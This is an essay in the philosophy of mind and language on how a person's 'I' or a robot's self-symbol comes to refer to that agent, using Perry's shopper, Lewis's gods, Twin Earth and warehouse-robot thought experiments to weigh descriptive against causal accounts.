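# How an Agent's Reference to Itself Can Be Fixed by Its Sensors and Actions

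## What it takes for an agent to refer to itself

An agent refers to itself when it uses a word or internal symbol that stands for that very agent. People do this with the word "I", and a robot may do it with a variable in its software. Philosophers call the relation between a symbol and the thing it stands for *reference*, and they call the thing the symbol's *referent*. A *self-symbol* is the word or internal symbol that an agent uses for itself. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s over what is special about such symbols. People who build robots or develop theories of ideal agents meet the same problem when they have to say what their agent's self-symbol stands for.

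Some expressions refer by *description*. "The tallest mountain" refers to whichever mountain is taller than all the others, or to nothing if two tie for tallest. The referents of *indexicals*, words such as "I", "here" and "now", change with the speaker, the place and the time. *On Knowing Who I am* (John Perry, 2023) sets out the usual treatment, which goes back to David Kaplan. Each indexical has a *character*, a function from contexts to referents. The characters of "I", "here" and "now" return the context's agent, location and time, respectively. This rule gives the referent of "I" once the speaker is known, but it doesn't explain why a variable in a machine's memory should count as an "I".

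*De se* thought (from the Latin for "of oneself") is thought about oneself as oneself, not just about someone who happens to be oneself. A *world model* is an agent's internal representation of its surroundings, which it uses to predict and plan. An agent can have a good world model that includes itself and still lack de se thought. *Précis of The Situated Self* (Ismael, 2011) compares self-location, for a mind that navigates by such a model, to the red dot on a map.

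### The shopper and the two gods

Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) opens in a supermarket. Perry followed a trail of sugar around a tall counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Finally he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, so he stopped following the trail and rearranged the sack.

Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. The belief was true, and the description fitted only him, but he didn't stop until he came to believe something he would put as "I am making a mess". Perry argues that no description can replace the "I". Suppose he thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. Believing that this philosopher was making a mess would lead him to check his own cart only if he also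 believed that he was that philosopher, and he would need "I" to express that belief. The description might also be wrong. If he had forgotten that he had shaved, and had gone to the A & P instead, the claim about the bearded philosopher in Safeway would be false, but his belief that he himself was making a mess would still be true.

Perry adds a mirror to the story. He sees a man in it, takes him for a shopper on the far side of the counter, points and says "he is making a mess". Perry needs no description to refer to the man, since he is looking at him, and the man is Perry himself. Yet he would still push his cart faster to catch up with the other shopper.

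Perry explains the case by distinguishing what a person believes from the *belief state* in virtue of which the person believes it. Well-meaning shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same belief state, which leads each of them to look into a cart. But they don't share a belief, because each has a different person in mind. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in the state that makes a person ready to say "I am making a mess."

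One might suspect that the shopper simply lacked some fact about the supermarket. David Lewis closed that way out. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who inhabit one world and know every proposition that is true of it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. (Lewis suggests that they might see every part of the world equally well, and so be unable to tell from where they see it.)

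The argument depends on Lewis's definition of a proposition as a set of possible worlds. To learn a proposition is to rule out the worlds where it is false. The gods have ruled out every world but their own, *w*, so they have no proposition left to learn. Two possibilities still remain, (*w*, the god of the tallest mountain) and (*w*, the god of the coldest mountain). Each is a *centred world*, a pair consisting of a world and one of its inhabitants. A god who found out which god he was would rule out one of these pairs without ruling out any world. Lewis concludes that the object of belief is in general a property that the believer ascribes to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain, and that a proposition is the special case of a property that all the inhabitants of a world share or all lack.

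Some metaphysicians would answer that there is another world, exactly like *w* except that the gods have swapped places, and that the gods' ignorance is about which of these worlds they are in. Lewis replies that even if this other world exists and a god is told he is not in it, the god still doesn't know which of the two mountains in *w* he lives on.

So an agent can have a true description that fits only itself and not recognize that the description is about itself. Even if it had every such description, it might still not recognize this.

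### Two robots and one map

Suppose two warehouse robots, A and B, are the same make and run the same program. Each has a copy of the same complete map, which overhead cameras keep up to date. The map shows every shelf and both robots, with A leaking oil at bay 4 and B undamaged at bay 9. A leaking robot should drive to the repair bay, and an undamaged one should keep working. But nothing on the map marks which robot is consulting it, so neither robot can tell from the map alone what it should do. Lewis makes a similar point with a portable map that has no "location of this map" dot, which can show the countryside accurately without showing its owner where he is.

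Suppose the program, *f*, chooses an action using only the map, *M*. Both robots have the same *f* and *M*, so either both drive to the repair bay or both stay. Adding detail to the map will not help, because both robots receive it. To behave correctly, the program must compute *f*(*M*, *s*), where *s* is an input that depends on which robot is running the program, such as a reading from the robot's own oil gauge or a serial number in its memory. The two gods have no input like *s*.

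The extra input fits easily into the ordinary theory of rational choice. Lewis assigns probabilities and utilities to centred worlds instead of worlds and leaves the rest of the theory unchanged. Suppose a trip to the repair bay is worth 10 to a robot that leaks and −4 in lost work to one that does not, while staying put is worth 0. Before it reads any gauge, each robot gives probability ½ to being A and ½ to being B. The trip then has an expected value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 4 = 3, so both robots go. Once they read their gauges, A goes and B stays, although neither has learned anything new about the warehouse.

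### Reference, identification and action

Three questions about these robots are easy to run together. Let SELF be the variable that each robot's program reserves for the robot itself.

The question of *reference* is what makes SELF, in A's memory, stand for A. The question of *identification* is how A finds out which of the two robots on the map it is. The question of *action* is what makes SELF guide A's wheels, as "I" led Perry to his cart.

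In a healthy adult the answers arrive together, which is probably why the literature so often treats them as one. Perry's story is about identification until he realises that he is the one spilling the sugar, and about action after that. His "I" refers to Perry throughout. Anderson and Perlis, however, separate two of the questions in *The roots of self-awareness*. They ask what a leaking robot, JP-B4, needs in order to believe that it itself is leaking, and separately what it needs in order to take itself to the repair shop.

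Robots A and B show that self-reference, self-identification and appropriate action can occur separately. Before A has read a gauge, it does not know whether it is at bay 4 or bay 9, but "SELF is at bay 4" is already true or false, depending on where A is. So SELF refers to A before A has identified itself. If SELF had no referent yet, the sentence would be neither true nor false, and A would have nothing to find out. A can also work out that SELF is the leaking robot and still not go for repair, if the connection between SELF and its motor routines has been cut. And if SELF is removed and the oil gauge is wired directly to the routine that drives to the repair bay, A does the right thing without any self-symbol.

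Anderson and Perlis also find a regress in identification. To learn "I am leaking" from "the robot at bay 4 is leaking", a system needs the premise "I am the robot at bay 4". If it infers that from another description, it needs another premise of the form "I am such-and-such", and so on. They conclude that some grasp of the self must come before any identification by description. They look for that grasp in how the system is built, together with a kind of stipulation, rather than in special self-knowledge. If they are right, a system's skill at identifying itself, however great, cannot explain how it refers to itself.

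### Doubts about the de se

In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attacked the whole tradition, denying that Perry and Lewis had found anything peculiar to thought about oneself. They returned to its argument about action in *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017), where they ask why François ducks under a table. The orthodox explanation is that he believes "I am about to be shot". Cappelen and Dever instead say he believes that François is about to be shot and that François will escape if he ducks, and he wants François not to be shot. They hold that this explanation is complete.

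An obvious objection is that a bystander could have the same beliefs and wishes about François without ducking. Cappelen and Dever answer with their "action inventory model", in which an agent forms many intentions in the third person but has a limited stock of actions it can perform. The agent performs an action when an intention matches it, and the unmatched intentions have no effect. Cappelen and Dever offer this as one way that action could work and don't claim that people work this way. In a more fanciful version, a helpful god watches François's beliefs and moves him under the table as soon as he has the right third-person ones.

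Teller's *Robots, Action, and the Essential Indexical* illustrates the point with two designs for a toy robot, neither of which contains anything that means "I". Coloured robots move about a grid with mirrors on every side, and a message board displays third-person notices, such as that the red robot is trailing sugar. In the first design, each robot has a register containing the name of its own colour, and it mends its sack when that name matches the one in the notice. In the second, which has no register, the robot stamps its feet, looks in the mirrors to see which colour of robot is stamping, and compares that colour with the notice.

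A second doubt is whether Perry's cases are unusual at all. According to the review of *The Inessential Indexical* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Cappelen and Dever think his arguments show only that replacing an indexical with another expression in an explanation of action can make the explanation false. The same is true of ordinary names. A Roman may admire Cicero and despise Tully without knowing that they are the same man, which philosophers call *Frege's puzzle*, after Gottlob Frege. In their review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Understanding 'I'*, Cappelen and Dever count Ofra Magidor among the present-day critics and trace the criticism to a 1990 paper by Ruth Millikan. Magidor calls the de se a myth in the title of her 2015 paper. These critics think that a good solution to Frege's puzzle would also explain the shopper's case, leaving no separate problem of the de se.

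The usual reply is that the two puzzles are different. Torre and Weber (2019) give several reasons in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*. The most useful is that objective information can solve a Frege puzzle but leave a de se puzzle unsolved. Learning that Cicero is Tully solves the Roman's puzzle, but robot A could learn that the robot at bay 4 is the one with the leak, the one with the older battery and the one nearest the door, and still not know whether to go for repair. Torre and Weber add that a de se puzzle can arise without the structure of a Frege puzzle. The two gods seem to be an example, since they already know every identity between things in their world.

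Perry also still holds that there are essential indexicals in the sense he originally meant, which he explains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022). That sense is narrower than many readers assumed. Anderson and Perlis quote a note in which he says that indexicals seemed essential for *expressing* certain thoughts, and that readers wrongly took him to mean that nobody could have the thoughts without them.

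The sceptics seem to be right that an agent can act well without any first-person representation, as Teller's robots do. But his design depends on the register that contains "red" being wired to the red robot's wheels and to no other robot's. Teller acknowledges this by making the wiring determine which modules belong to one robot. The inventory model relies on a fact of the same kind. A and B may both intend that A drive to the repair bay, but only A's motors can move A there, so the stock of actions, which is another version of *s*, has to differ between robots whose maps are the same. Both sides of the dispute over the de se need such a fact about the agent, but they disagree about whether the agent must *represent* it.

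### A description or a cause

There are two rival accounts of how a self-symbol refers. On the *descriptive account*, it refers to whatever uniquely fits the information attached to it. If A's program has filed "at bay 4" and "leaking oil" under SELF, then SELF refers to the one thing in the warehouse that fits both descriptions, which is A. This account is attractive because it matches how the map's users would explain many of its other labels, allows reference to things the agent has never had contact with, and requires only what the agent already stores.

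The rival view is *causal anchoring*, which holds that causal relations fix the referent, whether or not the agent represents those relations. Two such relations are candidates. Through an *input link*, a system's sensors store information under its self-symbol, as when A's oil gauge writes its readings under SELF in A's memory. Through an *output link*, states that contain the self-symbol control the system's own actions, as when "SELF must go to the repair bay" turns A's wheels but not B's. On this view, SELF stands for A because of such causal connections, however wrong the entries under SELF may be.

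The two accounts differ when an agent is wrong about itself. Suppose a software fault files B's entries under SELF in A's memory, so that A's program now has "SELF is at bay 9" and "SELF is not leaking". Only B fits those entries, so on the descriptive account SELF now stands for B and both sentences are true. This is hard to accept, because A is leaking oil at bay 4. A has made a mistake about itself, which is possible only if SELF still stands for A. Perry's example of the forgotten shave works in the same way. So does another of his examples, discussed by Lewis, in which a madman named Heimson believes that he is David Hume. If "I" in Heimson's thinking stood for whoever best fitted his picture of himself, it would stand for Hume, and Heimson would be right.

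Duplicates cause a different difficulty. Just after start-up the two robots have the same entries under SELF, perhaps only "a warehouse robot of this make". Whatever the entries are, if they are the same in both memories they fit the same things, so the descriptive account has to give both symbols the same referent or give them none. Yet A's symbol ought to stand for A and B's for B. (Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth story makes a similar point about the word "water".)

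A defender of descriptions could say that SELF refers to nothing until the robot has gathered enough information to single itself out, but then a freshly started robot would have no question about itself to settle, and the two gods would not be ignorant of anything. A better reply is to include a relation in the description, such as "the robot whose gauge is sending this reading". Lewis himself allows this, giving the example "mountain I live on top of". The description then fits A when A uses it and B when B uses it, but it does so because of the link between a gauge and a memory, which is what the causal account appealed to. The remaining disagreement is over whether A must represent that link or need only have it. A robot too simple to represent its own wiring still seems able to be wrong about where it is, which favours the causal side, though not decisively.

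The causal account must also explain why an agent can be causally connected to itself and still not think of itself as "I". In Perry's mirror example, light travelled from Perry to the glass and back to his eyes, and it put information about him under the symbol "he" in his mind. This causal route carried information well enough. Lewis counts watching as a relation of *acquaintance*, in which the thinker's states depend extensively on the thing in a way suited to passing on reliable information.

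## How causal relations can fix what a symbol stands for

Given Perry's mirror example, a defender of causal anchoring has to say which causal relations count. A prior question is why causes outside the mind should fix reference at all. Putnam and Saul Kripke persuaded many philosophers that they do, with arguments from the first half of the 1970s about words such as "water" and names such as "Gödel".

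### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, attacked two assumptions he thought philosophers had long held together. One is that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its *extension*, the set of things the word is true of. Putnam had in mind *narrow* psychological states, which don't require anything to exist except the person who is in them. Jealousy of a rival is not narrow, because it requires the rival to exist.

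The argument runs as follows.

1. If both assumptions hold, two speakers in the same narrow state give a word the same extension.
2. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar₁ on Earth and his double Oscar₂ on Twin Earth were then in the same narrow state when they used the word "water".
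3. The extension of Oscar₁'s word was H₂O, and the extension of Oscar₂'s was XYZ.
4. So the two assumptions can't both hold.

Putnam defends premise 3 against the objection that in 1750 "water" covered both liquids and that its meaning narrowed when chemistry arrived. His defense depends on how people teach the word. Someone points at a glass and says "this is water". The word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided that the glass contains what speakers nearby usually call "water". Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take a great deal of science. An English speaker of 1750 who called a cup of XYZ "water" would therefore have made a mistake, even though nobody could yet have corrected him.

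Premise 2 has a smaller flaw. People consist largely of water, so Oscar₂ could not be an exact double of Oscar₁. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem with a revised Twin Earth, where pots and pans are made of molybdenum and the inhabitants call that metal "aluminum". A speaker from Earth and one from Twin Earth who know no metallurgy can be in the same state when they use the word, even though the first means aluminium and the second means molybdenum. Putnam also admits that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech, yet his word "elm" applies only to elms.

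In 1750 the extension of "water" depended on the liquid in the speaker's surroundings, since no expert could have told water from the liquid on Twin Earth. The extension of "elm" when Putnam uses it depends instead on other people, who can tell elms from beeches and whose usage he follows.

### The chain behind a name

Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, argued that the descriptions a speaker associates with a name don't usually fix whom it refers to. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which doesn't distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann, but they still refer to Feynman when they use his name. On Kripke's view, speakers can also refer to someone when the only thing they believe about him is false. Suppose that Kurt Gödel stole the proof that arithmetic is incomplete from an unknown man called Schmidt. If "Gödel" referred to whoever discovered the proof, then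 people who believe only that Gödel discovered it would be talking about Schmidt. Kripke thinks it's plain that they would instead be saying something false about Gödel.

His alternative begins with parents who name a baby. They talk about the child to their friends, and the name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. Kamp (2022), in *The Links of Causal Chains*, calls the start of such a chain a "baptismal" ceremony and describes how the first users pass on their command of the name. A speaker later in the chain refers to that child even if she has forgotten where she heard the name.

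A speaker may also be wrong about where she heard a name. In one of Kripke's examples, a man learned "Cicero" from Smith, who used it for the Roman orator, but now believes he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The man still refers to the orator, because the chain through which he actually got the name leads back to the orator.

Kripke called this a better picture of reference rather than a theory. He saw that a causal chain alone does not fix what a name refers to. A chain may run from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not talking about the saint. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, the chain leads back to the emperor, but the name refers to the aardvark. He therefore requires that each person who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. He concedes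 that this condition already relies on the notion of reference.

Little of this applies directly to a warehouse robot. Nobody baptised A with the word SELF, which B's program also contains, and neither robot intends to follow anyone's usage. The causal links also differ, since a name traces back to one past event, while A's oil gauge may write a new reading under SELF every second. But in causal anchoring, as in the "Cicero" example, the actual connection fixes the referent, whatever the user believes about it.

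### Two robots in the same internal state

Putnam noticed that his argument applies to "I". He writes that if he has a double on Twin Earth, both may think "I have a headache", and each "I" refers to the man who thinks it. He adds that it doesn't follow that his concept of himself differs in any way from his double's.

To make the same case for SELF, suppose that robots A and B have identical memories and are each at bay 4 of separate but identical warehouses. A's tank is nearly empty, and its gauge reads 10 per cent. B's tank is nearly full, but its gauge has jammed at 10 per cent. Both memories now contain the sentence "SELF is low on oil", which is true in A's memory and false in B's. Since "low on oil" means the same in both, the difference has to come from SELF, which stands for A in A's memory and for B in B's.

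Let *n* be the internal state that robots A and B share, *e* a robot's relations to things outside that state, and *r*(*n*, *e*) the referent of its self-symbol. Then *r*(*n*, *e*_A) = A and *r*(*n*, *e*_B) = B, so *n* alone does not determine the referent.

*n* may still be relevant, since the way a program uses SELF may well be what makes SELF a self-symbol rather than a label for the nearest shelf.

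The case also does not show which part of *e* fixes what SELF refers to. A's processor wrote the token of SELF in A's memory. The token sits inside A's casing, A's gauges supply its entries, and it guides A's wheels. The company's books may list it under A's serial number. B's token has all the same relations to B. Any one of these relations, or several together, would give the right referents, so choosing among them requires cases in which they would give different referents.

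A sceptic can still reject the first step and hold that SELF doesn't refer to anything, so neither sentence is true or false. Teller's robots act well without a symbol that means "I", and perhaps A and B do too. But then B would not have been mistaken about itself when it drove off to refuel although its tank was full.

### The producer rule

A linguistic rule already seems to fix what the English word "I" stands for. In *Demonstratives*, Kaplan (1977) separates words such as "that", which need a pointing finger or something like it, from *pure indexicals* such as "I", whose linguistic rule is enough to fix the referent in every context. A speaker who says "I" refers to herself, even if she points at someone else, believes she is someone else or intends to refer to someone else. Cohen (2008) explains in *Kaplan on Demonstratives* that the agent this rule picks out is the person who uses the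 expression, for example by uttering or writing the sentence.

The *producer rule* generalises this to anything that can produce a symbol. A token of "I" (one particular occurrence of the word) refers to whatever produced it. The philosopher Lucy O'Brien examines a version of the rule in her book *Self-Knowing Agents*. Kapitan (2012) discusses the book at length in *Agency and First-Person Reference*.

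The producer rule handles the twin robots, since A produced one token and B the other. It also handles Heimson, because he produces his own thoughts, whatever he believes about Hume. It even covers Kapitan's example of an amnesiac whose senses are all anaesthetised but who can still think about himself as "I", a case that is awkward for any account based on the senses. Similarly, a robot with its sensors unplugged and its motors locked might store "SELF has no readings", and the rule would still supply a referent. It is therefore reasonable to ask what sensors and motors could add.

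The sensorimotor relations may be needed to explain why the producer rule applies to SELF. A's processor also produces tokens of "SHELF_12" and "ROBOT_B", and these don't refer to A. Kaplan grants in a footnote that certain intentions of the speaker make a sound the first-person pronoun and not, say, a nickname for Irving. A's program has no such intentions, and A belongs to no community of speakers who know the rules of English. So something in the way the program uses SELF must set it apart from "SHELF_12". The obvious candidates are that A's gauges write their readings under SELF and that A's wheels respond to commands containing it. These relations would then make SELF a first-person symbol, and the producer rule would determine which agent it refers to.

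The word "produced" also causes problems. Kapitan notes that puzzles about answering machines require a careful statement of what it is to produce a token, and that fiction and dictation require further adjustments. When a boss dictates "I resign" to a secretary, the boss is the one who has resigned. Candidates for the producer of a SELF token in A's memory include the processor that executed the instruction, the program that contains the instruction, the robot that houses both, and the engineer who wrote the code. This difficulty rarely arises with people, because everyone already knows what sort of thing a speaker is.

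O'Brien bases a different objection on Lewis's two gods. Both gods can know the producer rule, and both can know which god uttered each "I". The god of the tallest mountain can therefore work out that the god of the tallest mountain refers to himself when he says "I throw down manna", and still not know that he is that god. O'Brien concludes that the rule doesn't explain how "I" expresses self-consciousness. This seems right, but it is an objection about identification, since the god's "I" refers to him throughout.

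So the producer rule explains the twin case if SELF is already an "I" and the producer is already known to be the robot, but it doesn't explain either of those conditions.

### The brain in a vat

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam applied his view of reference to the old sceptical question of how we know we aren't brains in vats. A computer feeds such a brain signals that give it the experiences of an ordinary life.

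Putnam's main premise, in the wording of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, is that a term refers to an object "only if there is an appropriate causal connection" between them. Resemblance isn't enough. An ant that happened to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand would not have represented him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* gives another of Putnam's examples, in which a Martian whose planet has no trees sees a blob of paint and forms an image exactly like someone's image of a tree. Putnam thinks the Martian's image is not an image of a tree.

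The brain has had no contact with vats of the kind that holds it. Its word "vat" is connected only to whatever in the computer produces its experiences of vats, so if the word refers to anything, it refers to that. The brain's thought "I am a brain in a vat" is not true, because the brain is not in anything its word "vat" refers to. Putnam's word "vat" refers to vats, so he concludes that he isn't such a brain.

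The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies that these brains have always been in their vats and that the arrangement came about at random. The first detail matters because if surgeons had put the brain there last week, its words would still have a causal chain leading back to the real trees and vats of its earlier life. Randomness matters because an outside designer who knew about trees might provide a similar chain through the program.

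Putnam's argument is about the words "brain" and "vat", and it doesn't settle what the brain's "I" stands for. By the producer rule, "I" stands for the brain that produces the thought. An account based on input and output links would instead make "I" stand for the modelled body, because the information that the brain files under "I" comes from the part of the program that models a body, and the brain's outgoing signals move that modelled body.

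Whether "I" refers to the brain or to the modelled body, "I am a brain in a vat" is not true. The two accounts differ on other sentences. If "I" refers to the brain, "I have two hands" is false, assuming that "hands", like "vat", refers to something in the program, because only the modelled body has hands of that kind. If "I" refers to the modelled body, "I am thinking" is false, because the modelled body doesn't think. Each account therefore makes one of the brain's most confident beliefs about itself false. A theorist could avoid this by taking "I" to refer to the brain and modelled body together, or could say that nothing settles what it refers to. An ordinary person doesn't face this choice, because the thing that thinks her thoughts also has her hands.

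### Which link in the chain?

A simpler version of the same difficulty arises for a warehouse robot. Suppose that A reads its position from marks on the floor. Light from a mark enters the camera, the camera's driver software turns the signal into data, and the controller writes "SELF is at bay 4" in memory. A power supply keeps all of this running. Each of these is a cause of the entry, which would not exist if any one were missing. Something has to make SELF stand for the robot and not for its camera, driver, controller or power supply.

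Philosophers of language call this *selection problem* the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as". Someone who names an animal in front of her is in causal contact with its visible surface, with the whole animal and with a member of several kinds, so something must determine which of them she has named. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who made the problem well known in *Language and Reality* (1987), concluded that she must think of the thing under some general term, such as "animal". Reference would then need a little description as well as a cause. A programmer can easily provide the description by declaring SELF to be a variable of type ROBOT. That excludes the camera and the power supply, but the causal link must still determine whether SELF refers to A or B. ROBOT is also a symbol, so something has to make it stand for robots rather than robot controllers.

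Supporters of a purely causal theory can reply that a cause produces its effect because of some of its properties and not others. The level of the oil moves the float in the gauge, and the colour of the tank makes no difference. This explains why the entry is about oil and not paint, but it doesn't help determine which link in the causal chain the entry is about. The voltage in the gauge's wire also causes the entry because of its own properties, and it usually matches the entry more closely than the oil does.

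Gareth Evans suggested in the 1970s that a name refers to the *dominant source* of the information its users associate with it. This rules out SELF referring to the power supply, which makes the entries possible but has little effect on their content. Suppose A has ten gauges, for oil, battery charge, temperature, wheel speed and so on. Each gauge affects only one entry, and a properly working controller passes all ten readings on unchanged, so only the state of A as a whole accounts for all of them.

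Suppose A and B share a warehouse again, but their gauges are wireless and a pairing error sends six of B's readings to A's memory. Most of the information under A's SELF then comes from B, so SELF in A's memory refers to B. If the error had affected only four gauges, SELF would still refer to A. The oil reading is among the six, and B is low on oil, so A drives to the refill station even though its own tank is full. On this view, A was not wrong to store "SELF is low on oil", because SELF refers to B and B is low on oil. The descriptive account gave the same unwelcome result when a fault misfiled B's entries. A defender of Evans could give some readings more weight than others, but would need a reason for the weights.

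An account based on *function* handles faults better. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, and biologists count the pumping as their function because it explains why animals with hearts survived. Ruth Millikan has built a theory of mental representation on functions of this kind. Machines get their functions from their designers. If engineers put SELF into the program to keep track of the robot that runs it, a wrongly paired gauge is a malfunction and SELF keeps its function, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping. SELF in A's memory would refer to A even if all ten readings came from B. It would not refer to the camera or the power supply, since nobody introduced SELF to keep track of them.

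But the engineers wrote one program for both robots, so the function they gave SELF can't be to track A in particular. It must be to track whichever robot is running the program. (Several copies running on one machine would need a finer rule.) The design therefore determines a relation, very close to the producer rule, and SELF refers to whichever robot stands in that relation to it. A theory of this kind also implies, oddly, that the "I" of the brain in the vat would refer to nothing, because that brain arose at random, without a designer or ancestors, and so its symbols have no function.

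A third proposal selects what a symbol stands for by the *role of the symbol's user*. Millikan also distinguishes the part of a system that makes a representation from the part that uses it, and she holds that what the representation is about depends more on the user. In A the users are the route planner, the brakes and the refill routine. When "SELF is low on oil" sends A to the refill station, the trip is worthwhile only if the robot that arrives there, which is A, is low on oil. After the pairing error A arrives with a full tank and wastes the trip, so the entry was false. This proposal gives the same result whether four, six or all ten readings come from B, which makes it the best of the three selectors on the warehouse cases.

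This account still needs a standard for what makes a trip worthwhile, and for a robot that standard presumably comes from its designers or owners, so the account again relies on function. It also explains little about a fixed monitoring station that only logs its own temperature, because the only user of that log is the person who reads it.

Even where the test works, it doesn't settle exactly what the referent includes. When A tows a trailer, its route planner has to store a greater width under SELF, or the trailer will hit the shelves. That is the width of the robot and trailer together, so the test, taken strictly, makes SELF stand for both whenever A is towing. People also say "I won't fit" about a car they are trying to park, but few of them think the car is part of them.

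## Referring to the system one's sensors report on

Most of a robot's stored information about itself comes from its sensors, much as a person learns about her posture, hunger and surroundings through her senses. The input link, the route by which the robot stores sensor information under a self-symbol, is therefore a natural candidate for what makes the symbol refer to that robot. Gareth Evans and John Perry both gave such links a central place in their accounts of first-person thought.

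### Evans on "I" and "here"

In *The Varieties of Reference*, published in 1982, two years after his death, Evans modelled "I" on "here". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evans on First-Person Thought* illustrates the comparison with a weasel. Someone who sees a weasel nearby is disposed to think "there is a weasel here" without first working out that the place where she sees it is the place she calls "here". Her perception of her surroundings controls her "here"-thoughts directly. Evans held that other channels, such as introspection and the sense of how one's limbs are placed, control "I"-thoughts in the same direct way. A person with a headache is disposed to think "I have a headache" without first finding out that she is the one who has it.

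Evans called such judgements *identification-free*. A judgement "*a* is F" depends on an identification when it rests on two others, "*b* is F" and "*a* is *b*". Perry imagines a library that lists its worst borrowers by card number. If he read that the holder of card 1234567 keeps returning books late, he would also have to know that the card is his to conclude that he himself is the culprit. When he judges that he has a headache, he doesn't have to identify himself with someone picked out in another way, such as by a card number.

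Evans's account has a second component, which concerns action, so it never relied on the input link alone. Zong (2017) complains in *Whatever Happened to Evans' Action Component?* that critics such as O'Brien wrote as if this component did not exist.

### Perry's self-notions

Perry describes a similar arrangement in terms of files. A *notion* is a mental file on one particular thing, and a *self-notion*, the subject of his 1990 paper *Self-notions*, is the file a person has on herself and expresses with "I". He can't define it simply as a file about its owner, because a person may have several of those. The physicist Ernst Mach once got on a bus, saw himself in a large mirror, took the reflection for a man at the far end and thought "what a shabby pedagogue". His file on the shabby man was about Mach, but it wasn't his self-notion.

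The difference lies in how information gets into the file and in what the file leads its owner to do. Perry (1998) writes in *The Self* that if Mach had wondered whether the shabby man had lint on his vest, he would have had to walk down the bus and look, but to find out whether he himself had lint on his vest, he would only have had to lower his head.

Looking down at one's front, feeling hungry and sensing the angle of one's elbow are what Perry calls *normally self-informative* ways of knowing. Van Leeuwen (2012), in *Perry on Self-Knowledge*, quotes his definition. A perceptual state S is a normally self-informative way of knowing that one is F if

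- a person's being in S normally carries the information that this person is F, and
- it normally doesn't carry the information that anyone else is F.

These channels can supply information to a file even when a person knows almost nothing else about himself. In Perry's example, a soldier named Elwood Fritchey wakes in hospital with amnesia. When the nurse brings food, he knows who is hungry and whose mouth the food should go into. He then reads on a list of missing soldiers that Elwood Fritchey was born in Broken Bow, Nebraska. He stores this fact in a different file, although it is also about him.

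Unlike a file for "here", a self-notion can also be permanent. Someone might think in Tokyo on Tuesday "Japanese is the official language here", and in Palo Alto on Friday "Senator Stanford used to live near here". If she put both in one file, she would have a false picture of some place. Different places are "here" at different times, but a person is only ever identical with herself, so she can keep adding to what she filed under "I" on Tuesday.

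A channel that carries information about an agent is an input link only if the information arrives under a self-symbol, which a robot's designer has to arrange. For example, a cat that pounces on a mouse has to see how far the mouse is from her, so her visual state also carries information about where she is. Van Leeuwen, following Perry, holds that she needs no notion of herself for this.

### Sorting without judgement

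Anderson and Perlis show how a designer could do this. Their leaking robot, JP-B4, uses the token "JP-B4" the way robot A uses SELF. If the robot had to recognise itself before it could record anything under that token, the regress they found in self-identification would arise again.

The engineers therefore start with sensors that can report on only one thing. A joint-angle sensor in JP-B4's elbow measures only that elbow, so the engineers can have it write its readings directly under "JP-B4". JP-B4's satellite-navigation receiver likewise reports only JP-B4's position, so they can store its output as at_location(JP-B4, x, y). In both cases, the program doesn't have to work out which robot a reading is about.

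Cameras and laser range finders are harder, because they pick up many objects. If JP-B4 recorded every leak it saw under its own token, it would go to the repair shop whenever it saw another robot, KQ-C5, dripping oil. Anderson and Perlis solve this using the coordinates in which the robot locates objects. A robot that has to reach for things needs their positions relative to itself, so the simplest design puts the robot at the origin. One perceived object will then always contain the origin, and the robot can follow a simple rule of recording whatever it perceives of that object under "JP-B4".

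The rule is not enough on its own if the camera can move. Suppose the camera locates a point at *p*. In the robot's own coordinates, the point is at *q* = *Rp* + *t*, where *R* is the rotation between camera and body and *t* is the offset. The rule applies to the object that contains *q* = 0. When the camera turns on its mast, *R* and *t* change, so the robot needs information about its own mast before it can find itself in the picture. Anderson and Perlis see that this raises the original puzzle again. They answer that the joint sensors supply the position of the mast without identifying anything. The joint sensors also give the position of the robot's arms, so when an arm comes into view where one of its own should be, the robot needn't work out whose it is.

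Anderson and Perlis insist that these are not rules of judgement, which would have the agent consider whether each item concerned her, using criteria that might or might not apply. In JP-B4 the layout of the channels sorts the items, "whether or not this is sanctioned by one's better judgment". They compare this to the case of someone who wakes in a laboratory and finds she has a robot body. Even if she is convinced that such transplants are impossible, what she sees when she looks down goes straight into her picture of herself. Similarly, someone who wakes up with the memories of a 300-pound football player, but in a quite different body, will feed the body she woke up in when she gets hungry rather than go looking for the football player.

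This is why they think the design settles how information first comes to be the robot's own. Every entry under the self-token seemed to require an earlier one, but the joint sensor's reading does not. The engineers fitted the sensor to that elbow and connected it to that memory, so the robot doesn't have to identify itself as the one the reading is about. In an animal, growth makes these connections. The robot can then identify itself by description in the ordinary way. For example, it might learn that it is the robot at bay 4 because its own receiver locates it there and no other robot is in the bay.

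### Immunity to error through misidentification

Judgements from such channels are safe from mistakes about whom they concern. Wittgenstein pointed out that after an accident I might see a broken arm at my side and think it is mine when it is my neighbour's. But if I say that I have toothache, it would be nonsense to ask whether I am sure that I am the one who has it.

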